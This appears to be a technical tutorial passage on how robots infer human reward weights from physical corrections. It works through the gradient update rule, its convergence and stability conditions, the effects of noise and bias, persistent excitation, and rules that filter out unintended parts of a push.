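In this derivation, the learning rate is the variance of the prior, so a robot that is surer of its first guess learns more slowly. If the model had included a rationality coefficient β, it would have multiplied α. Without it, the learning rate also has to account for how reliable the person is. The formulas also imply that the robot's belief is a normal distribution centred on the latest estimate, with variance α no matter how many pushes the robot has felt. Even after fifty consistent pushes, the robot is no more certain than it was at the start, and another push moves the estimate as much as it would have then.

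The rule is easier to justify as a small step from the current estimate than as a summary of all the evidence. In the one-dimensional case, the exact and approximate log-likelihoods both have a slope of 0.4 at the robot's current weight of 0. After the step, the robot replans and compares the next push with the best path under the new estimate. As the path improves, the person has less to correct, which keeps the weights from growing, although this does not show that they settle on θ*.

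One error remains even for small steps. The exact gradient subtracts the average features expected from a noisy person, but the rule subtracts the features of the robot's planned path. This does little harm for height, because accidental errors go up as often as down. Accidental tilt, though, counts as tilt whichever way the cup tips. The exact gradient subtracts the tilt expected from clumsy pushes, but the rule subtracts the planned path's tilt, which is zero, so it treats all the accidental tilt as something the person wanted.

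### One update in numbers

In this example, θ has two entries, one for closeness to the table and one for closeness to the person, and a fixed weight on path length sets the scale. The true weights are (0.5, 0), as in one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, so the person wants the cup close to the table and does not care how close it comes to them. The robot's estimate starts at (0, 0), with α = 0.5.

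At each waypoint, let closeness fall evenly from 1 at contact to 0 at 45 cm. The person presses the cup down by 6 cm at the fourth waypoint and, without meaning to, pulls it 3 cm towards themselves. The tent lowers the seven waypoints by 18 cm in total and brings them 9 cm nearer to the person. The features therefore change by 18/45 = 0.4 and 9/45 = 0.2, and the update is

(0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.2) = (0.2, 0.1)

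The first weight has covered two fifths of the distance to its true value. The second was right before the push and is now wrong. The robot's next path will be lower, as the person wanted, and also somewhat closer to them, which they may have to correct with another push. (A variant of the rule that updates only the feature that changed most would have left the second weight at 0.)

With ordinary distance instead of the velocity norm, the feature changes would have been a third as large, and tripling α would have given the same update. For small pushes, doubling μ has much the same effect as doubling α. An engineer who tunes the learning rate on a real arm therefore also compensates for choices about how to spread a push.

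### The same rule without a model of human error

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to choose routes as an expert would, without engineers hand-tuning the penalty for each kind of terrain. They looked for feature weights under which the expert's route beats every other route, by a margin that grows with how different the other route is. At each step, the learner plans the best route under its current weights, with a bonus for departing from the expert's route. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the expert's route and away from those of its own, and shrinks all the weights slightly.

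Without the bonus and the shrinkage, this is Losey and colleagues' rule, with the expert's route in place of ξ_h. With the bonus, the weights keep changing until the expert's route scores better than the other by a clear margin. Without it, they stop changing as soon as the two routes match. Ratliff and colleagues also describe an online version, in which the expert may correct a suggested path. Its learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so the tenth correction counts a tenth as much as the first, while Losey and colleagues keep α constant.

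The *preference perceptron*, from *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), is closer still. The learner starts with all its weights at zero and proposes the option that scores best. The user returns a better one, and the learner adds the difference in features to its weights. The user's option only has to be an improvement, not the correct answer that an ordinary perceptron requires, and the paper still bounds the learner's average regret. A push on the arm likewise usually improves the path without making it perfect. Losey and colleagues note that their rule is the preference perceptron if ξ_h is the robot's own path with one waypoint moved, as in the first row of the table above.

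*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) reaches the perceptron's update by a shorter route. Charge the robot a loss of 1 whenever its action a differs from the teacher's action â. That loss has no useful gradient, so replace it with

1 + θ·(φ(a) − φ(â))

The robot chose a because no action scores higher under θ, so this quantity is always at least 1 and never less than the loss. Its gradient is φ(a) − φ(â), so a gradient descent step moves θ in the direction of φ(â) − φ(a).

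None of these derivations requires people to be Boltzmann-rational, so doubts about the exponential are not enough to reject the rule. However, their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they all score options with a weighted sum of features. The gradient of that sum with respect to the weights is just the features, so almost any method that raises the score of what the person did and lowers the score of what the robot planned will subtract one feature count from another.

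Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, write the whole family as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α g(x, u_h, u_r, θ)

where the learning rule g can be any formula that depends on the person's action. The version they use in their experiments is

g = ∇ (R(x_h; θ) − R(x_r; θ))

with the gradient taken over θ. Here x_h is the next state if the person pushes, and x_r is the next state if the robot acts alone. For a weighted sum this reduces to φ(x_h) − φ(x_r), the same subtraction for a single state, with no need to deform a path. The general form also covers rewards that are not weighted sums, in which case the same push can change the estimate by different amounts depending on what the robot already believes.

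### What the approximations cost

In the planar simulation, the gradient rule had about an eighth more regret than the QMDP solution, which is slower to compute. The comparison therefore measures only the regret added by the steps of the derivation that come after QMDP. The QMDP robot's belief covered only two values of the weight, 0 and 1, and gave the true value, 1, a starting probability of 0.1. Losey and colleagues set α so that both robots had the same estimate of the weight after the first push. The simulated person in that comparison pushed as the observation model predicts. In another simulation, the person guided the arm back to the preferred path whenever it strayed too far. The QMDP robot again learned faster, and the person had to correct it at one fewer timestep.

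The test is easy because the rule has only one weight to learn, so it cannot attribute a push to the wrong feature. Matching α to the QMDP robot's first update also gave the rule a well-chosen learning rate, but nobody could set α that way for a new person.

The user study tested the whole method on a real robot arm and compared learning with impedance control. None of the ten participants had used the robot before. In three tasks, the robot tilted the cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop, and the researchers asked participants to correct the motion while pushing as little as possible. Each person did every task twice with each method, and the researchers varied which method came first.

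The reductions in force (F = 86.29), pushing time (F = 75.52) and the cost of the resulting motion (F = 21.85) were all significant at p < 0.0001. The cost measure covers only the feature that needed correcting in each task. Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, the analysis appears to have treated the 120 attempts as independent, although they came from ten people. This would exaggerate the significance, but the differences are so large that the conclusion probably still holds. In the survey, participants rated the learning robot 5.10 out of 7 for sparing them effort and 4.80 as a collaborator, compared with 1.25 and 1.80 for impedance control.

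The researchers had also expected people to find the learning robot more predictable. People rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response to a correction at 4.70 for the learning robot and 4.90 for impedance control (p = 0.82). Their ratings of whether the response was surprising didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.37). Ten people are too few to show that the two methods are equally predictable. Bajcsy and colleagues report that a second attempt brought a marginal improvement under impedance control but none under learning, and suggest that a robot that always springs back may be easier to get used to.

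The study compared the rule with a robot that learned nothing, so its results support learning from pushes in general more than they support this rule. Any method that lowered the path after a downward push might have done as well. In the worked update, an accidental pull towards the body taught the robot a false preference for being close. This could not happen in the study because each task had only one unknown weight.

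## When does the estimate converge to the true preferences?

The gradient rule sets the size and direction of each change in the estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate converges to θ*. To find out when it does, Mehta and colleagues treat learning as a dynamical system whose state is the estimate θ, whose input is the person's action and whose equilibrium should be θ*. Each push changes the estimate by αg. In the rule of Losey and colleagues, g is the change in the features.

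Mehta and colleagues use "stability" to mean that the estimate converges to θ*, but the word has other meanings in related work. In *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learned policy is stable if the robot's motion under it always settles at its goal. In stochastic approximation, the theory of finding the zero of a function from noisy measurements, some authors call an estimate stable if it stays bounded, even if it never converges to the correct value, as *Convergence of Stochastic Approximation via Martingale and Converse Lyapunov Methods* (2022) points out.

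### What a single push has to do

Let e = θ* − θ be the error in the estimate and V = ‖e‖² its squared length. A push changes the error to e − αg, so the squared error changes by

V(t+1) − V(t) = ‖e − αg‖² − ‖e‖² = α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g)

The push brings the estimate closer to θ* exactly when

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0

Here V serves as a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the equilibrium whose steady decrease proves that a system is stable.

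A step brings the estimate closer to θ* exactly when it is shorter than 2‖e‖ cos ψ, where ‖e‖ is the current distance to θ* and ψ is the angle between the step and the direction to θ*. A step aimed straight at θ* can overshoot by almost ‖e‖ and still reduce the distance. A step 60 degrees off has to be shorter than ‖e‖, and at 90 degrees or more no step is short enough.

In the earlier example, the true weights on closeness to the table and closeness to the person were (0.5, 0). The robot started at (0, 0) with α = 0.5, and a slightly crooked push changed the features by (0.4, 0.2). Suppose the person repeats exactly the same push:

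| Pushes so far | Estimate | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.3) | (−0.1, −0.3) | 0.10 |

The first two pushes reduce V, and the third cancels the reduction from the second. Before the third push, the step is at right angles to the error, so e·g is zero and the step can only increase V. A different learning rate would not have brought V below 0.05, because all the estimates lie on one line and (0.4, 0.2) is the point on it closest to θ*.

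In practice the third push would be smaller, because the robot replans after each push and leaves the person less to correct. The simulated people in Losey and colleagues' experiments stop pushing once the arm is within a set margin of the path they want. When a simulated person made no mistakes, the estimate converged to (0.5, 0).

### The stable input set

The inequality also shows which pushes would help at any given moment. Dividing by α² and completing the square gives

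‖g − e/α‖ < ‖e‖/α

so the feature change has to lie inside a ball centred on e/α, with a radius of ‖e‖/α. This ball gives the *stable input set*, the human actions that move the estimate closer to θ*. At the start of the example, the ball has its centre at (1, 0) and a radius of 1, so even a very crooked push helps. After two pushes, the centre has moved to (0.2, −0.4) and the radius has shrunk to 0.45. Now almost the only pushes that help are those that move the cup away from the person.

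The ball's radius is proportional to the error, so someone whose hand slips by the same amount every time will make mostly helpful pushes while the robot is badly wrong, and more and more harmful ones as it gets nearly right. A lower learning rate enlarges the ball. As α approaches zero, the ball comes to include every push that points less than 90 degrees away from θ*, but each push moves the estimate very little.

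Mehta and colleagues call the stable input set a basin of attraction. In control theory, that term usually means the set of starting points from which a system reaches its equilibrium, whereas the stable input set contains actions and changes whenever the estimate does. The stable input set also depends on the learning rule, because a push that produces a good step under one rule can produce a bad one under another. Mehta and colleagues therefore train a correction to the rule that brings more pushes into the set.

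The inequality contains θ*, so the robot cannot check it during an interaction. It can only compute the plane that cuts its latest step in half at right angles. The step helped if θ* is on the same side of the plane as the new estimate, but the robot cannot determine which side that is. Mehta and colleagues instead evaluate the inequality offline, using hypothetical values of θ* and simulated pushes. The inequality can therefore help in designing a learning rule, but a robot cannot use it to detect that its learning has gone wrong.

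Losey restates the condition for gradient descent on any loss function, with θ standing for the weights of a neural network that controls the robot. The algebra is the same, but distance to θ* is less meaningful for a network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged but can change the weights a lot. A network could therefore get further from a particular θ* while its behaviour improved. A reward with three or four named features and a fixed scale doesn't have this problem.

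### Why a decrease at every step is not enough

Mehta and colleagues describe their inequality as sufficient for global asymptotic stability, which means that the estimate converges to θ* from any starting point. It is not quite sufficient. Suppose that a person's corrections get feebler, so that they multiply the error by 1 − 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, and every one of them reduces the error, so the inequality holds at every step. But the product of the factors up to n = N is

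(N + 1) / 2N

which never falls below one half. A robot that began with an error of 0.5 in the weight on height would still have an error of 0.25 after any number of pushes, each of which had helped.

In *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) show that a strict decrease in V at every step proves convergence if the next state depends only on the current state, and does so smoothly enough. They suppose, for contradiction, that V approaches a limit c above zero. The state would then stay inside a closed ring around the equilibrium. The decrease in V is a continuous function of the state, so it has a smallest value above zero on that ring. V would fall by at least that amount at every step and eventually drop below c, which is a contradiction.

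The robot's next estimate also depends on the push, and two pushes made when the estimate is the same can differ. The decrease at a given distance from θ* can then become smaller each time, as in the example, and the proof fails. For systems that vary over time, Bof and colleagues require V to fall by at least W(e) at every step, where W does not depend on time and is above zero everywhere except at e = 0. A sufficient condition for the learning rule is therefore

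α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) ≤ −b‖e‖²

for some fixed b > 0. The squared error then shrinks by at least the fraction b with every push, so the estimate converges exponentially.

People will not satisfy the inequality all the way to θ*, because they stop pushing when the cup's path is good enough, and then g is zero. If the inequality holds only while the error is larger than some distance r, the estimate will get within r of θ* but may get no closer. In general, we can guarantee no more than this for Losey and colleagues' simulated people, given their margin of error.

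*Parameter Estimation of Nonlinearly Parameterized Regressions without Overparameterization nor Persistent Excitation* (2019) contains a bound with the same structure as the counterexample. The bound multiplies the initial error by 1/(1 + κΔ²) for each step, where Δ measures how informative the data are and κ is a positive constant. The product tends to zero only if the values of Δ² sum to infinity. In the counterexample, the fractions removed (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on) sum to only about 0.64.

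### Noise and bias in a single weight

Even a careful person will sometimes push the wrong way, so no realistic person satisfies the inequality every time. A rule with a single weight shows what happens on average. Suppose the person's correction is proportional to the remaining error, plus a mistake w:

g = ke + w

The constant k measures how strongly the person's corrections respond to an error in the robot's weight. The error after the push is then

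e′ = e − α(ke + w) = (1 − αk)e − αw

If there are no mistakes, each push multiplies the error by 1 − αk, so the error shrinks to zero if αk is between 0 and 2. The estimate approaches θ* from one side if αk is below 1, overshoots by less each time if αk is between 1 and 2, and overshoots by more each time if αk is above 2. Mehta and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a robot that carries a cup past a pitcher. If the person overcorrects, the robot alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and the person has to keep intervening. Stability depends only on the product αk, so a learning rate that suits a gentle user may be unstable with a forceful one.

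Now suppose the mistakes are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If v is the variance of the error, one push turns it into (1 − αk)²v + α²σ². Once the spread has settled, this has to equal v again, which gives

v = ασ² / (k(2 − αk))

The estimate never comes to rest. It keeps moving around θ*, and the learning rate determines how widely. For k = 1 and σ = 0.2:

| Learning rate α | Each push multiplies the error by | Pushes needed to remove 90% of the error, without noise | Lasting standard deviation |
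|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 22 | 0.87 |

Raising the learning rate α above 1 makes learning both slower and noisier, so there is no reason to do it. Below 1, a higher rate makes learning faster but noisier, and the designer has to trade speed against noise. The standard deviation of the estimate is roughly proportional to the square root of α when α is small, so halving it takes a quarter of the learning rate and about four times as many pushes. *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives the same square-root law for gradient descent in general, and describes a compromise in which the learner keeps a large step until progress stalls and then reduces it.

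Averaging the estimates is another remedy. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) explains that, with a constant step size, the estimate oscillates around a mean. For a quadratic loss, that mean is the optimum. The one-weight rule behaves like the quadratic case, so the running average of the robot's estimates would converge to θ* even though the individual estimates do not. A robot could plan with this average, but after only a few pushes the poor early estimates would still affect it.

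Neither remedy works against bias. If the mistakes have a mean of b instead of zero, the average error settles where ke + b = 0, that is, at

e = −b/k

The formula does not contain the learning rate α. Suppose the true weight on closeness to the person is 0, and with each push the person accidentally pulls the cup towards themselves, adding b = 0.1 to the feature change. With k = 1, the robot's weight rises to 0.1, where the person's deliberate effort to keep the cup away cancels the accidental pull, so their pushes no longer change the weight on average. With a lower α, the weight reaches the same wrong value more slowly and fluctuates less around it. The offset shrinks only if the person reacts more strongly to the error (a higher k) or the robot knows about the bias and subtracts it.

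### Letting the learning rate fall

If the lasting spread depends on α, the robot can reduce α as it goes. Robbins and Monro, who introduced stochastic approximation in 1951, used step sizes for which

Σ α(t) = ∞ and Σ α(t)² < ∞

*Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the steps must sum to infinity so that the estimate can reach θ* from any starting point, and that their squares must have a finite sum to control the variance. A rate of 1/t meets both requirements, but 1/t² falls too fast to meet the first. With k = 1, that rate gives the factors 1 − 1/n² that left half of the error in place.

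The proof uses the same V as Mehta and colleagues do. In the one-weight rule with unbiased noise, the expected squared error after a push is

V − 2αkV + α²k²V + α²σ²

The push reduces V by an amount proportional to α, while the noise increases it by an amount proportional to α². A theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, stated in *Cooling Noisy Population Protocols* (2026), completes the argument. Because the α² terms have a finite sum, the theorem implies that V converges to a limit and that the total amount removed, Σ 2αkV, is finite. But the values of α sum to infinity, so any limit above zero would make that total infinite, and V must therefore converge to zero.

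This demands less of people than the inequality for a single push. A person may often move the estimate the wrong way, as long as their corrections point towards θ* on average. For this to work, *Stabilization of stochastic approximation by step size adaptation* (2010) requires the noise to have a mean of zero given everything that has happened so far. A person who tends to pull the cup towards themselves does not meet this requirement. With a falling learning rate, the robot's estimate would then converge to the wrong weight, θ* + b/k.

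With k = 1 and α = 1/t, the estimate after n pushes is θ* plus the average of the n mistakes. If σ = 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.1 after four pushes, which is good for a fifteen-second task. But the speed of convergence depends heavily on k. If the person responds a tenth as strongly (k = 0.1), 59% of the initial error remains after 100 pushes, even without noise. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* makes the general point that good step sizes depend on constants of the problem, and here one of those constants, k, is unknown for a new user.

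The learning rate in Ratliff and colleagues' online method is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so it satisfies both of Robbins and Monro's conditions. Losey and colleagues' constant rate does not, because its squares add up to infinity. This matters less when the robot receives only five or ten pushes, and a constant rate also lets the robot adapt if the person changes their mind.

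### A rule that drifts away from the right answer

So far, the person's mistakes have come from outside the model. But a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes depend on the reward, which creates a problem for Losey and colleagues' *all-at-once* learning rule, so called because it updates every weight after each push. The argument below is a new derivation from their definitions, not a result in their paper.

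Suppose that the robot's estimate is already correct, so that θ = θ*. Its planned trajectory ξ_r is then the best one by the person's own standard. The person chooses ξ_h with Boltzmann probabilities, so ξ_h is sometimes the best trajectory and sometimes a worse one, but never a better one. The average step is

α (E[Φ(ξ_h)] − Φ(ξ_r))

The dot product of the average step at θ* with θ* is α times the average reward of the person's choices minus the highest possible reward. This is negative unless all the options are equally good, so the average step is not zero. If all the weights are free to change, the step has a component in the direction of −θ*. The exact likelihood gradient does not have this problem, because its average at θ* is zero.

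In general, the direction of θ changes as well as its size. This can change the best path, whereas shrinking all the weights in proportion would leave it the same. In the earlier example, the direct path spends 2 units of time over the laptop, and the detour avoids the laptop but is 1 unit longer. The true weights on length and on time over the laptop are both −1, and β = 1. The robot starts with both weights correct, so it plans the detour, and its weight on length stays fixed.

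On 73% of carries the person also takes the detour, and the estimated weight does not change. On the other 27% they slip and take the cup over the laptop, which raises the estimate by 2α. The estimate therefore rises by 0.54α per carry on average, although it was right to begin with. Once it passes −0.5, the robot judges the direct path to be better and plans that instead. The person then usually steers it round the laptop, which lowers the estimate by an average of 1.46α per carry, so it ends up fluctuating around −0.5.

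While the weight hovers there, its average change must be zero. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) relies on a similar balance for ordinary gradient descent, where the average gradient is zero once the estimate's fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern. For the all-at-once rule, zero average change means that the robot's plans must on average spend as much time over the laptop as the person's choices do. The robot therefore plans to carry coffee over the laptop on about 27% of carries, as often as the person does it by mistake, even though a robot with the true weight would never do it.

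If the reward falls off quadratically around the best path in d independent directions, a Boltzmann-rational person loses an average of d/(2β) in reward, so the estimate drifts faster when the person is noisier (lower β) and when their path can vary in more directions. Physical corrections reduce this drift, partly because pushing takes effort, which in Losey and colleagues' model keeps ξ_h close to the planned path. People also tend to leave the arm alone when it is doing well, and the rule changes nothing when there is no push. The drift should therefore matter most for robots that learn continuously from someone who always has a hand on the arm, or from complete demonstrations. To remove it, the robot would have to estimate the average features of a noisy person's paths, which reintroduces the normaliser that the rule was designed to avoid.

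### Features that never vary

With several weights, the estimate can also stop short of θ* because the person's pushes never test some of them. Suppose that each push reveals the error only in one direction, x, so that g = (x·e)x. The squared error then changes by

−α(2 − α‖x‖²)(x·e)²

If α‖x‖² is below 2, the length of the error e never increases. *Passivity and Immersion based-modified gradient estimator* (2022) gives the corresponding result for a standard gradient estimator, whose error also never grows. But the error does not shrink when x is at right angles to e.

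For example, the person may sit where lowering the cup always brings it closer to them by the same amount. Every push then has x = (1, 1). The true weights are (0.5, 0) and the robot starts at (0, 0). The two weights rise together and stop at (0.25, 0.25), where the remaining error is (0.25, −0.25) and x·e = 0. While the person sits there, the robot's estimate of the reward for lowering the cup is exactly right. If the person then moves to the other side of the table, lowering the cup takes it away from them. The two effects now cancel out in the robot's estimate, so it no longer favours carrying the cup low.

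Control engineers would say that the pushes lack *persistent excitation*. A sequence of inputs is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a constant c > 0 such that, in every window of T steps and for every direction v of length 1,

Σ (x·v)² ≥ c

In other words, every possible error has to show up by at least a fixed amount in every window. If it does, and the learning rate is small enough, V falls by a fixed fraction over each window, even if some steps don't reduce it. Convergence requires this uniform decrease.

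Without it, only part of the estimate may converge. For one kind of adaptive controller, *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that the part of the error that the data excite shrinks exponentially, while the rest does not change. The weight on a feature that never varies therefore keeps the value the designer gave it. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also warns that prediction errors can go to zero without the parameters reaching their true values. In the example, the robot is still wrong about what the person wants even though it correctly predicts the reward of every movement it sees.

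Successful learning also tends to remove the excitation it needs. As the cup's path improves, the person pushes less, and they have no reason to vary features they don't care about. The data therefore depend on the estimate, as they do in many adaptive systems. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015) introduces a weaker form of persistent excitation for such cases. Its window length and constant can depend on the set of starting points.

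### Adaptive control methods for inferring rewards

Kamalapurkar, Self and their colleagues have applied this kind of analysis to online inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (2018) estimates an agent's cost function online for a class of linear systems, and *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (2018) extends the approach. Their methods use the fact that an agent acting optimally must satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which balances the current cost against the change in the cost still to come. If both costs are weighted sums of known functions, each observed moment gives a linear equation in the weights. The learner can then update its estimates of the weights as an adaptive controller would, and a Lyapunov function can be used to prove that the error shrinks.

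Persistent excitation requires variation that never ends, which is hard for a person to provide. These methods record informative moments and reuse them in later updates, so that a finite amount of variation is enough. *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) uses an *observer*, a filter that reconstructs the system's state from measurements. Among other conditions on the recorded data, the reconstructed states must vary in every direction, and so must the products of every pair of their components. To improve the accuracy and speed of the estimate, the learner chooses which moments to keep so that the resulting equations are as little redundant as possible.

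A system with n state variables has n(n + 1)/2 such products, so the learner needs at least that many recorded moments. The seven-jointed arm has 14 positions and velocities, so it needs at least 105. A sensor can record 105 moments in a couple of seconds, but moments from one smooth push are nearly identical and would fail the test. A pilot who constantly adjusts an aircraft therefore provides much more varied data than someone who nudges a cup twice.

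These methods also start from an agent that acts optimally. Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, consider an agent whose trajectories are suboptimal because an unknown outside force disturbs them. An observer estimates the force, and the learner uses the estimates to model the agent's dynamics, then infers the reward from this model and the disturbed trajectories. They prove guarantees with Lyapunov theory and demonstrate the method in one simulation. The method suits disturbances such as a gust of wind that blows an aircraft off course. It is less clear that it would suit a person's clumsy hand movements, because the robot then receives the mistake and the intention as a single force and has no independent way to separate them.

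Even rich data from a perfect agent may fit more than one reward. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim to converge to an equivalent solution, a cost function that produces the same behaviour as the true one. This corresponds to the robot acting as if it knew θ*, with the same risk that the two cost functions will produce different behaviour in a new situation.

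More recent papers make the data requirements more explicit. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* (2026) covers nonlinear systems with measurement noise, but still has to assume persistent excitation because any real set of demonstrations is finite. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) works out when another observation is redundant, for an agent that repeatedly plans a short way ahead in a linear system with quadratic costs. If the new state lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the states already observed, the agent's action there gives no new information about its costs. If only the linear part of the cost is unknown, one observation reveals as much as any number could. The redundancy results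 assume that the learner sees the agent's optimal action without error. When a person's behaviour is noisy, repeating a movement still helps to average out the mistakes, but it cannot reveal a preference about something that the movement never varies.

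## Which parts of a correction should the robot learn from?

The crooked push in the running example changed the features by (0.4, 0.2), but the person intended only the first change. The all-at-once rule learns from both. A lower learning rate does not remove a bias that recurs with every push, so the robot has to separate the intended part of a push from the rest before it updates. Researchers have tried several ways to infer what a person intended. Each relies on an assumption about people, and when that assumption is false, the robot can ignore a change the person intended.

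### Keeping only the largest change

Losey and colleagues assume that a person is trying to correct one feature at any given moment, though they may move on to another a moment later. To infer which one, the robot considers how its planned path would change if the weight on feature i went up slightly. The feature totals along the path would shift in the direction

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r)/∂θ_i

A perfect corrector who wanted to change only that weight would shift the features in the same direction. Real pushes match it roughly, so, writing ΔΦ for Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), Losey and colleagues use the model

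P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

and choose the i that makes the observed change most probable.

J_i is too slow to compute during a push, so the method replaces it with a vector that has a 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere. This assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The most probable i is then the feature that changed most, and the *one-at-a-time* rule updates only that feature's weight. The features need comparable scales, because otherwise tilt in degrees would usually show a larger change than height in metres just because of the units.

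In the running example, the rule keeps (0.4, 0) and moves the estimate to (0.2, 0) instead of (0.2, 0.1). If the person repeats the same push, the squared distance to the true weights (0.5, 0) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and then to 0.01. Under the all-at-once rule, the squared distance never fell below 0.05.

Losey and colleagues simulated a person with these true weights, whose pushes were noisy and biased towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the all-at-once robot at 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56. With the all-at-once rule, the person accidentally taught the robot to come close early in the movement and then had to undo that. When the person made no errors, the two rules behaved identically.

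However, keeping only the largest change just postpones the effect of a bias. Suppose each push changes each feature by the remaining error in its weight, plus an accidental 0.1 for closeness to the person. With α = 0.5, the error in the table weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 over three pushes. The intended change is larger than the accidental one in each of these pushes, so the closeness weight stays at 0, whereas the all-at-once rule would have raised it to 0.09. On the fourth push, the intended change is only 0.06, so the robot learns only from the accidental change. If the person keeps pushing, the closeness weight approaches 0.1, as it would under the all-at-once rule. The robot avoids this only if the person is satisfied with the path and stops before the fourth push.

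The shortcut for J_i can also make the estimate worse when features change together. In the earlier example, the person sits where lowering the cup always brings it closer to them by the same amount. The all-at-once rule splits the credit between height and closeness and stops at (0.25, 0.25). The one-at-a-time rule has to pick one feature. It reaches the correct (0.5, 0) if it picks height every time, but if it picks closeness every time, it stops at (0, 0.5), which is twice as far from θ* as the split answer.

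The rule is also slower when the person wants to change two things. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.25), the push (0.4, 0.2) points straight at them, but the rule still discards the second number. If the person keeps pushing in proportion to the error, the one-at-a-time rule needs six pushes to get about as close to θ* as the all-at-once rule gets in three.

This reasoning implies that the rule should help most when only one weight is wrong, but Losey and colleagues' second user study found almost the opposite. Twelve people corrected a seven-jointed arm whose reward features were path length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person did both tasks with both rules.

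When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule produced weights that matched the true ones better (p < 0.0001), and the path planned from them had lower regret. When only height was wrong, the rule better preserved the cup's angle, which was already correct, but its final path was further from the ideal distance to the table (p < 0.001). The distance may have been worse because pressing down on the arm often twists the cup. Whenever the twist was the larger change, the rule would have discarded the information about height.

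In both tasks, the rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But the rule did not significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed, and there was no overall difference in the regret of the path the arm followed.

Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule did well on the harder task because teaching several things at once is more complex. The instructions may also have helped. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how the two rules differed, though not how to teach. Someone who knows that the robot updates one weight at a time might straighten the cup and then lower it, which makes the rule's assumption true. The study therefore cannot show how well the rule would work with people who have not had it explained.

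### When no feature explains the push

The one-at-a-time rule always updates a weight, even when the person is correcting something the robot has no feature for. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) propose in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that the robot first estimate whether its features can explain the push.

They rely on people not wasting effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup drops by a centimetre along the way, a much smaller push would have produced the same drop, so they probably had something else in mind. Let u_h be the actual push and u_h* the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. If people choose pushes with Boltzmann probabilities and effort is the cost, Laplace's method gives an approximate log-likelihood for the rationality coefficient:

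(k/2) log β − β(‖u_h‖² − ‖u_h*‖²) + constant

where k is the number of components in a push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_h‖² − ‖u_h*‖²))

Ghosal and colleagues needed a calibration phase to fit β to a person, whereas this formula gives a new value for each push. Suppose a push has three components and the robot's only feature is height. A push of 2 downwards and 0.5 sideways wastes 0.25 units of squared effort, so β̂ = 6. A push of 0.5 downwards and 2 sideways wastes 4 units, so β̂ is about 0.4.

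The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that the correction concerns a feature it knows, using distributions fitted to earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers had assigned. Written for rewards instead of the paper's costs, the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α w ΔΦ, with w = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀)

L₁ = exp(θ(t+1)·ΔΦ) measures how well the new weights explain the change in the features. L₀ is the probability density of that change if the person meant to correct something else and the features varied at random around their planned values. Because θ(t+1) appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically. If p = 1, the equation is the ordinary gradient rule, and if p = 0, the robot learns nothing. If L₁ and L₀ are equal, w = p, so a push with p = 0.1 that would move the estimate by (0.2, 0.1) under the ordinary rule moves it by only (0.02, 0.01).

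Bobu and colleagues collected the earlier pushes by asking 12 people to correct an arm carrying a cup, once per run, by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the cup's angle. The arm did not learn during these runs. The researchers later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot without the filter would have learned from them.

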